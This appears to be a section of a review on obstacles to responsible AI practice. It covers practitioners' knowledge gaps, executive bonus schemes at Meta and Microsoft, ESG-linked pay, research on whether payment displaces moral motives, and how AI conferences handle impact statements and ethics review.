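The review mostly records what practitioners say about their work. Only nine of the studies had participants from Asia. All nine reviewers had published studies of this kind, and five work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field well but may share the habits of other researchers in it.

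### Awareness and technical knowledge

Until about 2022, many developers told researchers that they had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed that their work raised no such issues. In later studies, people in a wide range of jobs could explain why fairness and explainability mattered. Most comparisons over time involve different groups of people, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

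Employers and lawmakers helped create this awareness. Some practitioners first took the subject seriously when their company announced a policy on it, and Europeans often said they were familiar with privacy because of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The work has also become more routine. Developers used to discover bias "by happenstance", but some companies now have standard procedures for testing models and include documentation in their performance targets.

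Practitioners' awareness of responsible AI has grown faster than their knowledge of it. In more than 120 of the 161 papers, practitioners lacked expertise or training, even when responsible AI was their job. Much of the missing knowledge was technical. Interview studies published between 2021 and 2025 repeatedly found that people who wanted to use fairness toolkits (software for measuring and reducing bias) didn't understand how the toolkits' measures differed.

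In an invented example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In the first group 60 would repay a loan, and in the second 40 would. A program approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay and nobody else, so it approves 48 applicants from the first group and 32 from the second. Equal opportunity, a common measure of fairness, compares approval rates among people who would repay. Both rates are 80%, so the program passes. Disparate impact, another common measure, compares approval rates among all applicants. The second group's rate is 67% of the first group's (32/48), which is below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb in hiring. A developer who doesn't know the difference between these measures could honestly report that the program is fair or unfair, depending on which one they used.

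Deng and colleagues describe worse mistakes. In a study by Balayn's team, many practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In an earlier study by Deng, participants who worried about sex discrimination deleted sex from the data. A model can often still infer a person's sex from other details, such as job history. Without the data on sex, developers also can't check whether the model treats men and women differently.

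Teaching the lender's developers philosophy would not prevent any of these errors. Philosophy can help the lender choose between the measures, but only once its developers understand them. Many of the reviewed papers recommend teaching ethics in computing degrees, partly so that students stop thinking of responsible AI as purely technical. The papers also describe people trained in ethics, law or design who struggle to turn principles into instructions that engineers can follow, so a philosopher hired by a lab may have as much to learn as the engineers.

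### Time, staff and credit

More than 120 of the papers also report that responsible AI work gets lower priority than other AI development. Companies assign engineers to core models first, which leaves few to test for fairness. Product teams usually set the timetable and budget, so the tests are often superficial. When responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch, its advocates meet resistance from senior managers. Some of their colleagues choose projects with more resources instead. Responsible AI work is even harder for start-ups, because they are trying to survive and rarely have a dedicated team.

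Rakova and colleagues heard much the same from their 26 interviewees in late 2019. Fourteen worked on responsible AI without a team, and many said it could be a "taboo topic" at their company. Several said their own seniority was the only reason colleagues took their concerns seriously. One data scientist had noticed ethical problems but explained that "more senior people are making the decisions". Companies also rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not the problem needed them, and teams with short deadlines ignored measures of long-term effects. The multitask model would predict that neglect, since long-term effects are harder to measure than a launch.

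These interviewees already worked on responsible AI, and 17 of them had degrees in social science, law or policy. They will naturally report that the organisation is an obstacle, because they already have the knowledge that other developers may lack. A developer who had never heard of disparate impact wouldn't have been in the sample, and couldn't have complained about lacking time to test for it.

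More recent accounts are similar. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Micarah Malone-Gawu interviewed people who build, manage or advise on AI. A consultant said "ethical vetting slows things down and becomes secondary to delivery timelines". An AI architect was tired of raising fairness when "every meeting ends with KPIs and deadlines". A data scientist said people who notice bias can't always act on it and still have to deliver the product. Another participant found being "the conscience in the room" a heavy burden.

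The participants did not blame only their employers. The same architect said that developers want to believe in their models, which makes faults harder to see, and one participant described a team that had successfully built ethics checks into its ordinary workflow. The study is small, and Malone-Gawu variously gives the number of participants as nine, ten and eleven. The dissertation also assumes that business priorities shape technical systems, so its conclusion that they do is weaker evidence than it seems.

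Better policies alone may not remove this obstacle. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, warns companies not to treat safety culture as a component they can install. In its account, culture determines which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one in an emergency. Junior pilots with the same training may do this at one airline but not dare to at another.

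### Four ways to win support

Practitioners who want more time or staff have to persuade someone to provide them. Deng and colleagues found that they appeal to four motives:

- Less effort. A tool that explains its own measures and fits into a team's usual workflow costs the team little time, so a manager has less reason to refuse it.
- Long-term profit. Responsible AI may protect a company's reputation, keep customers' trust and prevent expensive legal trouble.
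- User demand. Work on explaining a model's decisions gains support when customers visibly ask for it.
- Regulation. A legal requirement turns an optional project into a condition of selling the product, and even the prospect of a law has led companies to create policies and jobs.

Rakova and colleagues recorded an early version of the second argument. Practitioners would ask in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the news organisation that had investigated COMPAS. They also argued that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than afterwards.

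Some management researchers want companies to make the financial value of responsible AI a core part of their strategy. But several studies in the review warn that arguments from profit produce surface compliance, and that companies adopt ethical practices selectively, when these suit the business. Suppose fixing a harmful feature would cost $2 million, and a scandal over it would cost $10 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected cost of leaving the feature alone is $1 million, so leaving it is more profitable. The fix pays only if the chance of exposure exceeds 20%. Practitioners who rely on the profit argument for years may teach their managers to consider only what a harm would cost the company.

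Regulation can make exposure more likely and more damaging, but it can also lead companies to comply only on paper. Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to discrimination law by setting up formal personnel procedures. Courts accepted the procedures as evidence of good faith, even where employers' treatment of staff hadn't changed. Deng and colleagues think AI rules should make companies justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found.

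### How far the evidence can separate the two

More than 120 of the 161 papers report each obstacle, but these counts don't show that the two obstacles are equally serious. A paper counts once whether every interviewee called an obstacle crippling or a few mentioned it in passing. At least 81 papers (121 + 121 − 161), about half the collection, report both. Researchers may keep finding the same obstacles partly because they ask about the ones that earlier studies reported.

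Comparing the two obstacles requires knowing what share of harmful flaws developers recognise and what share of those their company fixes. Suppose developers recognise 60% of the harmful flaws in their products and their company fixes 20% of those, or 12% of all harmful flaws. Training that raised recognition by 30 percentage points, to 90%, would increase the share of all harmful flaws fixed to 18%. Giving developers enough time and authority to fix 50% of the flaws they recognise, also a 30-point rise, would increase it to 30%. Doing both would increase it to 45%. The organisation is the bigger obstacle in this example, but knowledge would be if the two starting figures were reversed. None of the reviewed research provides these figures for a real company.

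Smith and colleagues surveyed product managers and estimated how the odds that someone had adopted a particular practice varied with conditions at work, allowing for company size and industry. Unlike a count of papers, this measures how strongly each condition is associated with adoption. For example, if 20% of people follow a practice without clear incentives, and incentives doubled the odds, about 33% would follow it with them. But the same respondents described both their practices and their workplaces, and someone who takes ethics seriously may notice more of an employer's support for it. A trial could avoid this problem by randomly giving some teams training, some protected time and a manager who must answer each concern, some both, and some neither.

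The answer may also depend on whom researchers ask. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, businesses most often name gaps in knowledge as an obstacle (59%), ahead of limited budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). In an earlier survey, McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, 51% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training. Someone answering on a company's behalf may find it easier to admit that staff need training than that managers have other priorities. Limited budgets also partly reflect what a company chooses to prioritise.

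Employees have the opposite temptation, to blame the organisation, because this excuses their own choices. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) tried to separate organisational obstacles from personal choices. It drew on interviews with 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, most of whom cared a great deal about the cause. One researcher wanted to work alongside the people a forced-labour tool would affect, but had a fellowship that provided no money, contacts or authority to do so, and eventually lost motivation. A technology developer said that ethics was the responsibility of whoever applied the technology. Both had recognised an ethical question and neither acted on it, but only the researcher lacked the means. This distinction relies on their own accounts, and nobody can be sure what the researcher would have done with more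 money.

The same interviews point to an obstacle besides ignorance and lack of support, which is disagreement about what responsible conduct requires. One investigator was willing to exploit any data that might expose traffickers, "regardless of any repercussions". The designer of a chatbot for potential victims collected as little data as possible and made the chatbot forget a conversation after two hours of inactivity, in case an abuser was watching. Both wanted to help victims. A lesson on fairness measures wouldn't settle their disagreement, and a bonus for responsible work would reward them both.

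Little of this research covers the leading AI labs. Most of the reviewed studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues call for research at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where speed and high stakes may create different problems. Access is difficult but possible. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews about a different subject, some of them with staff at such companies. Interviewees described massive commercial incentives to improve models quickly, and said that "deep believers" in AI's potential often leave universities to join the labs. Staff like these probably understand the statistics better than most of the practitioners in the review, so a course on fairness measures might teach them little. But they may be no better prepared to decide whose values a chatbot should reflect, and the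 colleagues they would consult probably share their enthusiasm.

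## What happened when companies tied pay to social goals

In 2019 Facebook added a social goal to the formula for its employees' bonuses, which is roughly what supporters of changing rewards recommend. The company, now called Meta, must tell shareholders how it pays its top executives, so outsiders can see how the goal affected those executives' bonuses. Microsoft made a similar change in 2024, with security as the goal.

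### Facebook's new bonus formula

As recently as 2017, growth in users and revenue helped determine executives' bonuses, according to Quartz. Employees' bonuses depended on six factors, which included user growth, more sharing by users and better products, as Lev-Ram (2019), in *Facebook’s Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on ‘Social’ Progress*, reported. On 5 February 2019 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that four goals would replace them for nearly 36,000 employees:

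- Deal with the main social problems that Facebook faced.
- Create new products that make people's lives better.
- Grow by helping the businesses that depend on its services.
- Explain more clearly what the company does and how it affects society.

The social issues included misinformation, privacy and security, but nobody outside Facebook knew how it would measure progress on them, according to The Irish Times (2019). Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, told Lev-Ram that there was no easy formula, though the company tracked figures such as the number of fake accounts it removed each day. That figure shows why progress is hard to measure, because it rises both when Facebook gets better at catching fake accounts and when people create more of them.

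Facebook's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2020), a document for shareholders ahead of their annual meeting, explains the calculation:

Bonus = eligible earnings × target percentage × individual percentage × company percentage

The target percentage was 75% for most of the top executives. The individual percentage reflected each person's performance and could be 0%, 85%, 100%, 125%, 200% or 300%. A committee of the board set the company percentage after considering progress on all four goals. The goals had no weights or target levels, and the committee had "full discretion" over the result.

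For the first half of 2019, Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, had eligible earnings of $435,385, an individual percentage of 125% and a company percentage of 110%. Her bonus was $435,385 × 0.75 × 1.25 × 1.10, or about $449,000. If the committee had been disappointed with social progress and set the company percentage at 100%, she would have received about $41,000 less.

An ordinary employee had less reason to respond. A hypothetical engineer who earns $100,000 in six months and has a target bonus of 15% would start from a bonus of $15,000. Raising the company percentage from 100% to 110% adds $1,500. With the company percentage at 110%, raising the engineer's own rating from 100% to 125% adds $4,125. The engineer can strongly influence that rating but has almost no effect on the company percentage, which depends on 36,000 people. If the engineer's manager gives high ratings for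 launches, the social goal hardly changes which work pays best.

The goal may still have been useful as a signal. An employee who wanted to delay a harmful feature could point out that the company had named social issues as a priority. But this would work only if colleagues believed the company meant it, and they could judge that by what the committee rewarded.

### What the committee rewarded

The social goal survived for years, though its wording changed. Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2022), Meta's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) and the statement that Meta (2026) published in April 2026 give the committee's decisions for later periods:

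| Period | Social goal | Company percentage | Social progress among the specific reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2019 | "Major social issues facing the Internet and our company" | 110% | No specific reasons given |
| Second half of 2019 | The same, with privacy, safety and security named | 110% | No specific reasons given |
| First half of 2021 | The same | 110% | Operation of the privacy programme |
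| Second half of 2021 | The same | 100% | Meeting regulatory obligations, and investment in privacy, safety and security |
| 2023 | "Societal issues related to our business" | 150% | None |
| 2025 | The same | 115% | None |

In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for violating an earlier privacy order. Facebook's compensation committee set the company percentage at 110% for both halves of that year. Much of the conduct behind the penalty came before the new bonus formula, so cutting bonuses for it might have been unfair to staff. But the formula named privacy as a goal and still allowed above-target bonuses in the year of a record privacy fine.

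By 2023 the company had moved the social goal from first place to third, after "Build awesome things" and "Make our business successful". The order may mean little, since none of the goals had a weight. To explain the bonuses for 2023, the committee cited product launches, revenue, and growth and engagement across Meta's apps. For 2025 it cited a 22% rise in revenue, 3.58 billion daily users, new wearable devices, and the hiring of AI staff for the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. User growth was again among the stated reasons for paying bonuses, although the 2019 formula was supposed to replace it. In both years the committee said that it had considered results in all four areas, but it gave no example of social progress.

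The small amounts at stake also limited the goal's influence. In 2025 Meta raised its top executives' target bonus from 75% to 200% of their earnings, which made the company percentage matter more. The finance chief, Susan Li, received a bonus of about $2.28 million. Even if a quarter of it had depended entirely on social progress, that would have been about $569,000, less than 3% of her $20.1 million total pay. Most of the rest was shares, which she receives over four years if she stays and which are worth more if the share price rises. Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes and has the final say on many products, takes a salary of $1 and no bonus, so the formula doesn't apply to him.

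### Engagement and safety inside the company

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. Facebook was then ranking posts partly by how many comments and shares they were likely to attract, a measure it called meaningful social interactions. Its researchers had warned that this rewarded angry and divisive posts. In an April 2020 note about a proposed fix, an employee reported Zuckerberg's view that the company would not launch it widely if it substantially lowered the measure. By then, the social goal had been in the bonus formula for more than a year.

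Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), a memo seeking shareholder support for a pay proposal, gives other examples. In 2019 Meta stopped an internal study after finding that people who gave up Facebook and Instagram for a week were less anxious, depressed and lonely. Zuckerberg rejected a formal proposal to ban beauty filters, which the company's research had linked to poorer self-image among teenagers. The memo also cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Meta's AI chatbots took part in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors. According to the memo, the company had loosened the chatbots' safeguards to increase traffic, and Zuckerberg had overruled staff who objected.

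Critics and campaigners selected these cases, and a list of the safety measures Meta adopted would give a different impression. When Lev-Ram wrote in 2019, the company had more than 30,000 people working on safety and security, including contractors, up from 10,000 a couple of years earlier. That expansion happened before the bonuses changed, so the new formula didn't cause it. The documents show staff recognising harms and proposing remedies, which is what ethics training is meant to achieve. But when a remedy threatened engagement, an unweighted goal in a bonus plan did little to help them.

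### Shareholders and child safety

Some investors wanted Meta to link pay to conduct more precisely. One shareholder proposal asked the board to consider weights or dollar amounts that reflected the costs Meta imposes on the economy and the environment. In 2026 another asked for a report on whether the company could tie senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety.

The board replied that its pay programme already supported the company's priorities, that its committee was best placed to design executives' pay, and that a report was unnecessary. Proxy Impact answered that the programme contains no specific, measurable or weighted condition on child safety, which Meta's own filings confirm. It also cited two verdicts. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about how safe its platforms were for children. The next day, a Los Angeles jury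 found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing products that harmed young people, and awarded $6 million. The verdicts are good evidence that the existing incentives didn't prevent serious problems, but not that a bonus tied to child safety would have prevented them.

Meta's shareholders rejected the proposal on 27 May by 4.78 billion votes to 169 million, according to the company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each, but they explain only part of the result. The blogger corpgov calculated in *Meta AGM Results* that excluding his votes raised support only from 3.4% to 11.1%. Earlier proposals on child safety had won 53.8% of the votes outside management's control in 2023 and 59.1% in 2024, according to the text of the 2026 proposal published by IPJC, a Catholic social justice group.

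Other investors wanted a say in executives' pay rather than leaving it entirely to the board. By corpgov's method, 87.3% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's supported an annual vote on it. Perhaps these investors wanted Meta to protect children but doubted that a bonus would do it.

They would have had reason to doubt it, because the obvious measures of child safety are ambiguous. Meta's reports of child sexual abuse material rose from 15.8 million in 2019 to 30.7 million in 2023, according to Proxy Impact. That could mean more abuse, better detection or both. After Meta began encrypting messages so that it could no longer read them, its reports fell by 6.9 million. A bonus for reducing reports would have rewarded an executive for making abuse harder to find, while a bonus for increasing them would have given the executive a reason to oppose encryption that protects everyone's privacy. A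 better measure might come from outside researchers who set up test accounts posing as teenagers and record how often strangers contact them.

### Microsoft's security priority

Microsoft tied pay to a narrower goal, security, after a serious failure. In 2023, hackers linked to China used weaknesses in Microsoft's systems to read the email of senior American officials. A US government review board concluded in April 2024 that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The following month its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

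In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that cybersecurity would determine one-third of the individual performance part of senior leaders' bonuses. That summer the company made security a "core priority" for every employee. Staff had to describe in their performance reviews what they had done for security, and neglecting it could count against them in decisions about promotions, pay rises and bonuses. This gave Microsoft engineers a personal reason to act, which Facebook's company percentage barely did.

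Nadella also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures. The bonus was $5.2 million, about half of what it would otherwise have been. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, mainly because of share awards, so even a large bonus cut can be small compared with the rest of an executive's pay.

Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its security programme and removed 730,000 unused applications that attackers might have exploited. By April 2025 it considered 5 of the programme's 28 objectives nearly complete and reported significant progress on another 11. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure whether the work prevented break-ins.

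In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that the company's first patch had not fully fixed. They broke into hundreds of organisations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The attack is a reason not to treat the progress reports as proof of success, though it doesn't prove that the new priority failed, since old software can contain flaws for years before anyone finds them. Microsoft changed its reviews, its leaders' bonuses and its engineers' assignments within a few months, so nobody can tell how much the pay changes achieved by themselves.

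Security is still easier to judge than social impact. Almost everyone at a software company agrees that a stranger reading customers' email is a failure. A company can hire people to attack its systems and count how many get in, or measure how quickly its engineers fix a known flaw. But people disagree about whether removing a misleading political post prevents harm or suppresses debate. The effects of a companion chatbot may take years to appear, and may help some users and harm others.

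Even in security, results are a poor basis for an annual bonus. Suppose a careless team has a 10% chance of a serious breach in a year, and a careful one has a 5% chance. Both teams will usually avoid a breach, so a year without one is weak evidence that a team is careful. Reviewers have to look at how the work was done, which requires someone who understands it.

Meta and Microsoft both develop AI models, so these cases show that AI developers can tie pay to a social or security goal. Neither company designed its scheme for decisions such as how to weight a chatbot's reward signals. Public filings are also a poor guide to how labs treat the people who make those decisions, because American disclosure rules mostly cover a few top executives. A lab that wanted credit for rewarding caution could publish its promotion criteria and the number of people promoted partly for preventing harm.

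### Pay tied to environmental and social targets

Many large companies outside technology now link executives' pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets, such as reducing emissions or injuries at work. In *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (2023), Cohen, Kadach and colleagues found that the share of companies in an international sample that did this rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. After companies adopted these targets, their ESG results tended to improve. The targets may have helped, but a company that already plans to cut its emissions also has good reason to tie bonuses to those cuts, so its results might have improved anyway.

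The Meta proposal published by IPJC cites research finding that non-financial measures in executives' pay increase a company's long-term value. Cohen and colleagues, however, found no matching improvement in financial performance. Investors who support social targets to increase profit may therefore be disappointed, though people who care about injuries or emissions could still reasonably want them.

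Executives rarely miss the ESG targets tied to their pay. *ESG Overperformance?* (Badawi and Bartlett, 2024) found that among large American companies that disclosed their results, only about 2% missed all their ESG targets, while about a fifth missed all their financial targets. Executives may have worked hard on the ESG targets, or boards may have set easy ones. A lab could also set an easy target, such as promising a bonus if 95% of its staff complete an ethics module when 94% already do.

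Outsiders often can't tell which explanation is right. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), the legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita examined pay at the hundred or so largest American companies. Most of those that used ESG measures disclosed too little for outsiders to judge whether executives had earned the money. The measures also tended to cover a small part of a company's effect on people, which could draw attention away from the rest. Meta's plan is an extreme case of the first problem, because it sets no target for executives to meet.

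Injury rates are among the better measures because an independent inspector can check them against medical and insurance records. Proxy Impact cites energy, mining and pharmaceutical companies that link bonuses to safety. But a mine can reduce its recorded injuries by discouraging miners from reporting them, so someone still has to audit the figures.

### Whether payment displaces moral motives

Some people object to paying for good conduct even when it is measured accurately. They fear that a developer who warns colleagues about harmful features out of conscience will start to treat warnings as a paid service, and stop giving them when the pay isn't worth the trouble. Quartz raised a similar concern about Facebook's plan, and doubted whether incentives for goodwill and honest citizenship ever work.

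The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then worth less than $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks. They stayed high after the centres abolished the fine.

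Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine led parents to see being late as buying extra child care at a low price, rather than as imposing on a teacher's kindness. Abolishing the fine made the extra care free but didn't bring back the old sense of obligation.

A fine for lateness is different from a bonus for good work, and the result depended on the fine being small, since few parents would have been late if it had been 1,000 shekels. The same economists tested the size of payments in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) and found that a small payment lowered performance while a larger one raised it. Students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those paid nothing for correct answers got about 28 right on average, those paid a trivial sum for each correct answer got 23, and those paid ten times that sum got about 35.

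Later findings are also mixed. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 laboratory experiments and found that promising people a tangible reward tended to reduce their interest in a task once the rewards stopped, while praise tended to increase it. But many of the tasks were puzzles and games, which people did for fun rather than out of duty. Blood donation is a closer comparison, because donors usually want to help. In *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (2013), Lacetera, Macis and Slonim reviewed studies of real donors and found that nearly all the rewards, such as gift cards, increased donations.

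This evidence counts against the claim that payment always displaces moral motives, but it suggests that some reward schemes are risky. A lab that paid $50 for each ethical concern raised would put a low price on speaking up, much as the day-care centres put a low price on lateness. Promotion for a record of good judgement is worth far more, and it also shows colleagues that the lab respects the person. It would probably do less damage to developers' own motives, although none of these studies tested it on developers.

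Facebook's bonus doesn't settle the matter either, because the company published no measure of how its employees' motives changed, and the reward for any one person's contribution was tiny. A lab that wants to pay for ethical work could first try the scheme in a few randomly chosen teams and keep monitoring them after the payments end. Abolishing a bad incentive doesn't always undo its effects, as the day-care centres found out too late.

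## Publication pressure and rules that ask researchers to discuss social impact

AI researchers' careers depend on the approval of other researchers as well as their employers. They usually publish their most important work at a few peer-reviewed annual conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, rather than in journals. Universities consider these papers when they hire and promote staff, and companies look for them when they recruit. A conference that asks authors to consider social impact can therefore reach researchers at many companies and universities at once, including some whose employers would not ask them to.

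### Why careful work can cost papers

Authors submit a paper to a major conference by a fixed deadline. Several reviewers criticise and score it, the authors reply, and the organisers accept or reject it. If the paper is rejected, the authors can revise it and submit it to another major conference a few months later. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted about a quarter of them.

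Low acceptance rates favour researchers who submit more papers. Suppose each paper has a 25% chance of acceptance. A doctoral student who submits four in a year has a 68% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.75⁴). A student who submits three, and spends the remaining time studying how people might misuse the work, has a 58% chance. The second student may write better papers, but that improves their chance of acceptance only if reviewers notice and value the difference.

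Delaying publication is also risky. The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) says that reviewers generally won't reject a submission for resembling a paper that appeared online after 1 March, but earlier papers can count against it. If a team skips a deadline to test for misuse, a rival may publish the same idea before the next one. The main text is also limited to nine pages, so discussing harm leaves less room for experiments that reviewers might demand.

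*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined what highly cited papers emphasised before conferences asked about social impact. The study covered the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and recorded every quality that they presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Sixty-eight percent mentioned no need in society that the work might meet. One paper discussed possible negative effects, another briefly mentioned them, and the other 98 did neither.

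Authors write papers to win over reviewers, so the study shows what they thought reviewers wanted, which may differ from what they cared about. Highly cited papers also tend to present general methods, whose social effects are less obvious than those of, say, a face recognition system. Birhane and colleagues also argue that researchers define performance and efficiency in ways that concentrate power. This is harder to establish from the text of papers, since a more efficient method can help a small laboratory as well as a large company. But the share of papers in the study with at least one corporate author did rise, from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% a decade later.

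### The NeurIPS experiment

In 2018, members of the Association for Computing Machinery's Future of Computing Academy proposed that peer reviewers require authors to rigorously consider the negative effects of their work as well as the positive ones. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), an archived copy of the proposal, compares computer scientists to medical researchers who describe a treatment's benefits and ignore its side effects. Under the proposal, a researcher who invents a device that lets disabled people do something without a helper would have to discuss the effect on helpers' jobs and the companionship that users might lose.

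Hecht and colleagues considered the objection that nobody can foresee how people will use a technology. They replied that authors already make uncertain predictions whenever they promise benefits. As a starting rule, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

The proposal called on universities and employers to consider which projects a researcher had chosen, so that someone who repeatedly did "anti-social research" would find it harder to get a job, tenure or promotion. It didn't ask conferences to reject sound papers merely because the work would probably do more harm than good. Conferences took up the idea of discussing harm but left out the career consequences, which were the part most likely to change what people work on.

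In 2020, NeurIPS required every submitted paper to include an impact statement on the work's possible effects on society. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that the requirement didn't apply. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics reviewers to examine.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words. About 10% of authors effectively opted out, and both length and opt-outs varied with the subject:

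| Subject area | Opted out | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, appeared in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, so the statement is an example of employing specialists as much as of getting ordinary researchers to reflect. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the great majority of authors finished their statement in under two hours, and nearly half took less than an hour. 16% of respondents sought outside help. Some supporters of the requirement said that its most valuable part was thinking about social impact.

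Authors discussed benefits somewhat more readily than harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude because an author can describe a serious danger without using any of those words. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of 300 statements more closely and found that some authors left out negative effects or denied that there were any. Authors apparently wrote about the harms that their field already discussed. Bias came up in 24% of the sample and privacy in 19%, but effects on work in only 6%, although Hecht's group had named lost jobs among its main concerns.

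Neither study measured whether the requirement changed research. Both examined the wording of finished papers, and most authors probably wrote their statements after they had chosen the problem and run the experiments. Thinking about harm might still have influenced an author's next project, but nobody tracked the authors' later work.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. The organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and introduced a checklist that asked whether the authors had discussed "any potential negative societal impacts". Discussions of harm now counted towards the page limit, although NeurIPS allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements. These discussions were also harder for outsiders to monitor than the separate statements, because authors could put them anywhere in the paper.

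*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2021 rules allowed NeurIPS to reject papers on ethical grounds. NeurIPS rejected one paper for that reason in 2021 and accepted several others conditionally. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (Jessica Hullman, 2024) notes that by 2023 the checklist question began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". That wording makes it easy for authors to avoid the question. ICML, by contrast, began requiring impact statements.

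In 2026 NeurIPS still requires authors to complete its checklist, but not to include a section on broader impacts. It tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should generally reward authors for being open about possible harm. It refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Ethics reviewers advise the other reviewers and suggest ways to reduce harm, but only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, in extreme cases. In its *Call for Ethics Reviewers*, NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as not punitive and says it has invited authors to revise and resubmit papers rejected on these grounds.

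### What authors do after an ethics flag

An ethics flag gives reviewers some influence, since authors who want a better score have a reason to promise changes. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the changes last once those reviewers are no longer involved. The study used ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those for rejected papers.

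Among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, they found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Authors had withdrawn 1,857 of the flagged papers or seen them rejected. The researchers searched for later versions, checked the likely matches by hand and kept 446. For each one they compared the reviewer's concern with the relevant parts of the old and new papers:

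| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer passage on limitations | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, authors did not change the criticised research. In the other 17%, they made changes such as removing details that identified people, adding safety tests or getting approval from an ethics board.

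Unlike the studies of impact statements, this one looked for changes in research, but it can't show how many of them the flags caused. Authors often improve a rejected paper anyway, and the study had no comparison group of unflagged papers, so the true effect could be smaller than 17%. It could also be larger, because authors who abandoned a project after a flag left no resubmission. Some flags are mistaken, and others call only for a change of wording, such as a clearer warning. In 6 of the 25 cases that the researchers examined in detail, the authors had already been following the relevant practice.

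Those 25 review histories help explain why so little changed. Authors often made partial concessions in their replies to reviewers, then left them out of the next version. Usually only one reviewer raised the ethical concern, while the rest discussed technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who emphasised ethics gave the paper a higher score than the others did, so the authors could reasonably conclude that ethics wasn't why the paper was rejected.

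Only three of the 25 authors agreed to an interview. One called peer review "really about an editorial process". Another, who compared it to a coin flip, had rewritten the introduction but left the results essentially unchanged. Three people can't represent a field, but their attitude makes sense if the next reviewers may not share the concern. If each reviewer independently has a one-in-three chance of noticing a problem, a new panel of three will miss it about 30% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔), and authors can keep resubmitting.

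### The checklist at EMNLP 2025

EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language), uses a longer form called the Responsible NLP Checklist. Authors answer 23 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". They must point to the relevant section of the paper for each "yes" and explain each "no". ACL Rolling Review, which runs the checklist, accepts a justified "no" but says it will reject papers without review if their authors systematically fail to answer properly.

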